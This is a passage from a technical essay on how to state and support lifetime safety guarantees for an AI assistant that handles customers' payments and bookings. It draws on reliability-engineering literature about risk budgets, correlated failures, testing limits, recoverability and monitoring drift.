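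Limiting the risk over the time left in the mission, instead of over a moving window, prevents this only if the planner also counts the risk already taken. Fowler, Er and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-SPECT*, plan flights for a drone that recharges on a ground vehicle, with a limit on the probability that it runs out of power on any flight. When the drone replans, their formula calculates a new allowance from the original limit and the risk reserved for flights beyond the planning window. They state that this preserves the limit for the whole mission, but the formula leaves out flights the drone has already made. If the limit is 0.01 and the first plan has two flights with a risk of 0.005 each, the formula allows a risk of 0.01 for the second flight once the first has succeeded. Judged from the start, the probability that both succeed can then fall to 0.995 × 0.99, or about 0.985, which is below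 the required 0.99 even though each plan meets the limit for the flights that remain.

*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) solves this by comparing each new plan with the old one. From the present state, the new plan must have at least γ times the old plan's probability of finishing safely, where γ is a factor of at most 1. The probability that the whole mission succeeds is then at least the first plan's probability multiplied by all the γ factors. If γ is always 1, replanning doesn't lower this bound. The planner always has a permitted plan, because keeping the old one satisfies the rule. In the drone example, the old plan gives the second flight a 0.995 probability of success, so with γ equal to 1, a new plan must give it at least 0.995.

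A lifetime budget of this kind has two drawbacks. First, the assistant can't take more risk after good luck. If three quiet months raise the probability of a clean year to 0.998, a new plan has to keep it there, although 0.99 was enough at the start. Second, bad luck can leave a particular customer with a probability much lower than 0.99 for the remaining time, because the rule preserves the probability only on average.

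Dividing a limit of 0.01 equally among 12,000 tasks also leaves each task a probability of less than one in a million. Wang and Gros show that on long missions such limits are close to outright prohibitions, so the assistant would ask more questions and refuse more tasks.

Someone also has to choose how long the lifetime is. For a service with no planned end, the developer could allow a risk of 0.005 in the first year and halve it each year after that, so the total never exceeds 0.01. By the tenth year, the allowance would be about 0.00001, and the assistant would probably be too hesitant to be useful. Most developers will have to accept either an end date or a total risk that keeps growing.

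### The same average rate with different victims

Most of the calculations so far assume independence. The table shows what can change without it, using three products that each have 10,000 customers for ten years. On average, 1% of each product's customers experience one violation in a given month, so each product's expected total is 12,000 violations.

| | Independent slips | The same 100 customers every month | A shared flaw that strikes everyone in 1% of months |
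|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a new customer has ten clean years | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Customers affected in a bad month | About 125 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of months with no violation at all | Practically none | None | 99% |
| Violations per affected customer over ten years | 1.7 on average | 120 | 1.7 on average |

If the same 100 customers experience violations every month, the cause might be an unusual feature of their accounts that the assistant mishandles, such as a requirement for two signatures. In that case, a customer who has no violation in the first month will never have one. An average doesn't show this pattern, so a useful guarantee would also limit the share of customers who experience repeated violations.

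A shared flaw is hard to detect in advance. Suppose all 10,000 customers have a clean first year. Counting 120,000 customer-months as independent trials gives an upper limit of about 0.0025% on the monthly risk, at 95% confidence. But if a flaw would strike every copy at once, the year contains only 12 independent trials, and the limit is 22%. Adding customers would not lower this limit, because they all run the same software. The finding that copies of one model tend to fail on the same missions suggests that the 0.0025% limit is too low for real products.

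The consequences also differ in kind. A bank can reverse 125 mistaken rent payments in a month, but 10,000 on the same morning, at €1,150 each, total €11.5 million and might take its staff weeks to sort out. A developer can limit such events by releasing each new version to a small share of customers first. This helps greatly if the release itself introduces the flaw, but it leaves the average rate unchanged if the flaw appears at random long after release.

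### Violations that people can undo

For many violations, the lifetime probability of no violations is the wrong measure. For example, a customer can cancel a dentist's appointment that the assistant booked without asking. If violations like this occur independently in 1 task in 1,000, the probability of none in a year of 1,200 tasks is only 0.30, but the probability of at most four is 0.992. The assistant therefore meets a 0.99 guarantee of no more than four violations a year, but not of none. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) recommends requiring no future failures for safety-critical software, and gives a version of its method that allows a set number of failures in less critical uses.

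Recovery time matters as well. Engineers describe systems that can recover from failure by their availability, the share of time they work. An assistant could be "99% available" if one mistake a day takes 14 minutes to undo, or if one mistake in ten years takes 36 days. Few people would consider these equally bad. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini think frequent short outages in air traffic control are probably more dangerous than rare long ones. For recoverable violations, a guarantee should give both a maximum rate and a maximum recovery time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* includes such recovery windows in its soft rules.

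Other violations cannot be undone, such as sending a customer's savings to a fraudster abroad or forwarding a medical record to an employer. Here the first violation matters most, so the customer needs to know the probability that one ever happens while the assistant has access. That probability can be much higher than the annual rate, since 0.1% a year is about 1% over ten years.

A limit for each customer can still be too weak, because 1% of a million customers is 10,000 people. Civil aviation sets its requirement with the whole fleet in mind. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the often-quoted limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour amounts to a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure occurs among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years. If a developer with a million customers wanted the same probability for the unconfirmed loss of anyone's savings in ten years, the risk per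 task could be at most about 1 in 120 billion.

Designers can partly choose which violations are recoverable. For example, a bank transfer is reversible until the money leaves the account. If the assistant holds every large payment to a new recipient for 24 hours and notifies the customer, many irreversible violations become recoverable. This delays those payments by a day, but it may be easier than proving that the assistant makes almost no mistakes.

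### Why testing can't support the most extreme claims

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to observe one failure of flight software that meets a failure probability limit of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They added that even this would leave large statistical errors.

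Butler and Finelli's calculation has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely, because testers can run through those inputs much faster than they would arrive in real life. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same limit. They set such systems aside because their subject was real-time control. An assistant with 100 tasks a month is closer to the exception, since a developer can simulate many customers in parallel. If an episode costs €0.10, the developer could support a 0.99 probability of ten clean years with about 3.6 million clean tasks, at a cost of roughly €360,000. The claim about a million customers' savings would need about 360 billion tasks and €36 billion. At least on paper, testing can support an ordinary lifetime guarantee for one customer, but not an extreme one for a whole customer base.

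Even a claim that is feasible to test depends on the simulated tasks resembling ten years of use. An assistant with eight years of accumulated emails and preferences may behave differently from a new one. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that changes over time requires even more testing, because testers have to sample every stage of the mission. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini observed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what can be validated, saying that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

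Their 1993 paper gives a simple rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a period t₀ without failures, the probability of surviving a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A year without violations gives even odds that the next year will also have none. To raise that probability to 0.99, the violation-free record must be 99 times as long as the future period, so a month without violations supports 0.99 for only about the next seven hours. Supporting 0.99 for the next ten years would require 990 years without violations, or one year without violations across 990 customers if their risks were independent.

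### What prior evidence and safe records can add

To claim more, the observer needs other evidence. A developer's earlier successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier products met their targets, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own. This is about 0.92 after ten successes and reaches 0.99 only after 98. The calculation also assumes the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a new generation of language models.

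Proof could give much stronger assurance. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance about software for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. In 2026, machine-checked proofs can give this assurance for narrow properties of ordinary programs, although they still need an accurate description of the environment the program runs in.

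Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show how to combine such evidence with an accident-free record. An assessor supplies only the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. The method makes worst-case assumptions about everything else and calculates a "confidence horizon", the amount of future use over which the probability of no accident stays at or above a required level. The table gives the horizon for a required level of 0.99.

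| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Confidence horizon, compared with the clean record so far | Horizon after one clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.04 times as long | About two weeks |
| 0.86 | 0.2 times as long | About ten weeks |
| 0.96 | As long | One year |
| 0.98 | 5 times as long | Five years |

The prior probability that the system has no fault is also a lower bound on the probability that it will get through any future period without a failure. If an assessor sets that prior at 0.96, the second probability can never be less than 0.96, however long the period, because a system without the fault can never fail because of it. A language model that reads free text can almost certainly misread a reply, so the method offers little help with the model itself. A prior of 0.96 might be defensible for a payment program with a proof.

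These figures assume constant use. If the number of vehicles in a fleet grows steadily from zero, a horizon covering as much use as the past record lasts only 0.41 times as long as the period so far. With fast-growing software, the horizon can be even shorter relative to the past record. If an assistant's customers double every month, the next month involves about as much use as all previous months together, so the horizon never gets much beyond one month. A developer can slow the growth to keep the horizon long enough for decisions.

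The main change since 1993 is therefore that a developer can justify a short, limited period of use and extend it as the clean record grows, instead of trying to prove a lifetime figure before release. Bishop and colleagues consider their model suitable for many vehicles with simple tasks in protected surroundings, but for consumer cars on public roads only in much more restricted cases. An assistant that reads strangers' emails resembles the consumer cars.

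The chance that a safety argument is wrong can matter more than the risk figure it supports. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, imagine an assessor who is 99% sure that the risk per use is at most 10⁻⁹, but thinks it could be as high as 10⁻³ if the argument contains a mistake. The worst-case estimate is then about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the 10⁻⁹ bound. Lowering that bound further would leave the estimate about the same, but finding mistakes in the argument would change it.

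The same reasoning applies to the assistant over its lifetime. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of an argument that the assistant has a 0.99 probability of going ten years without a violation, but thinks a violation is practically certain if the argument is wrong. The assessor's overall probability of ten years without a violation is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. If the two numbers are equal, each has to be about 0.995 for the overall probability to reach 0.99.

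Clean records can also mislead when the trials resemble one another. Salako and Muhammad report earlier findings that small departures from independence can have a large effect on conservative estimates. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a cautious assessor who allows for correlation can eventually become less confident as clean runs accumulate, because strongly correlated tests of a slightly substandard system would also produce a very long series of clean runs. For the assistant, a hundred thousand more simulated rent payments from the same template would be weaker evidence than a few hundred tasks of kinds it hasn't met.

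### How a bound expires

All these calculations assume that the assistant and its surroundings stay the same. The most obvious exception is a model update. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. A developer who updates the assistant every two weeks never accumulates a long record for any version.

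Evidence gathered before conditions changed may still have some value. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. They want to claim that its probability of failure is at most 1 in 1,000 per driving scenario. Their assessor is initially 80% confident that this probability is below 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence in the claim is 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

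The exchange rate depends on the assessor's assumptions, so it doesn't carry over directly to an assistant. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention software updates and retraining as similar changes, but leave them to future work. An assessor might find it harder to be 90% confident that a new language model is no worse than the old one, because an update can improve most behaviour but damage one skill.

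A bound can stop holding when the users change, even if the software doesn't. Early customers may be enthusiasts who check every payment, while later ones may include people who signed up because they find banking confusing. Attackers also learn which messages get past the assistant, so last year's hostile emails are a poor guide to next year's.

Customers adapt too, and φ can fail to reflect the change. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 has the wrong recipient on the confirmation display. New customers catch 95% of these errors, but after a year of routine approvals they catch only half. Approved payments to the wrong recipient become ten times as common, rising from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000. If "informed" means only that the assistant displayed the details, all of these payments satisfy φ. The measured satisfaction probability stays the same even though confirmation has become a worse proxy for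 agency, so the developer needs a separate check, such as asking a sample of customers what they have just approved.

Bensalem and colleagues treat the conditions under which a guarantee was established as part of the guarantee. Their second layer defines these conditions, called the operational design domain. If the agent leaves this domain, for example because a bank redesigns its website, all later guarantees lapse, and the system restricts the plan or hands over to a person. The layer also limits how long the agent may run within the domain before a checkpoint. They list as an open problem how to keep guarantees meaningful as conditions drift.

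Monitoring can show that something has changed. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a drift score that weights broken rules at 0.6 and the difference between the agent's recent mix of actions and a baseline at 0.4. It could detect an assistant that suddenly sends far more emails, but not customers who have stopped reading. Checking random tasks gives more direct evidence. If reviewers examine 1,000 tasks a day and the violation rate rises to 1%, they will almost certainly find a violation on the first day. If the rate rises to only 1 in 10,000, finding the first violation takes ten days on average, and at one in a million it takes almost three years. Monitoring protects much better against large changes than against the small ones that matter for irreversible harm.

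After an alarm, the old bound no longer applies, and setting a new one takes fresh evidence. An expiry date limits how long an undetected change can go on. Renewals have to share the error allowance, just as successive versions do. If a 5% allowance is split equally among 12 monthly renewals, each renewal needs about 1.8 times as many clean trials as it would with the full 5%.

### The assistant's guarantee, rewritten

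"Human agency is preserved with probability 0.99" includes none of this information. A version that a developer could defend might read as follows, with figures chosen for illustration:

> The assistant must show the customer the recipient, the cost and whether the step can be undone, and receive a "yes", before it makes a payment above €50, sends a message outside the household, or makes a paid booking or cancellation. For a randomly chosen adult customer in their first year, the probability of no violation in a month of up to 100 tasks, including ordinary levels of hostile email, is at least 0.99. The developer has 95% confidence in this figure because 299 randomly chosen customers each completed such a month and reviewers found no violation. If a violation occurs, the assistant tells the customer within an hour, and in at least 95% of reversible cases the developer undoes the action within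 a day. The payment program is proven to send no money without an approval for the same amount and recipient, but the proof doesn't cover the customer's understanding or a stolen phone. Payments above €500 to new recipients wait for 24 hours. Each new version reaches at most 1% of customers in its first week, and the 0.99 doesn't cover a flaw that affects all customers at once. The figure applies to one version of the assistant and four named banks. It expires after three months, or earlier if the model, the tools or a bank's payment page changes, or if monitoring finds a higher violation rate. The guarantee doesn't cover whether customers had good alternatives, whether they can still manage without the assistant, or how its actions affect other people.

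Over the three months, the probability of no violation is at least 0.97, whether or not the months are independent. A customer who wants 0.99 for the whole period would need a monthly figure of about 0.9967, and the developer would need about 900 customer-months without a violation to support it. The recovery figure needs its own evidence, such as 59 randomly chosen reversible violations that the developer undid in time. A good assistant will produce few such violations in real use, so the developer would have to stage them.
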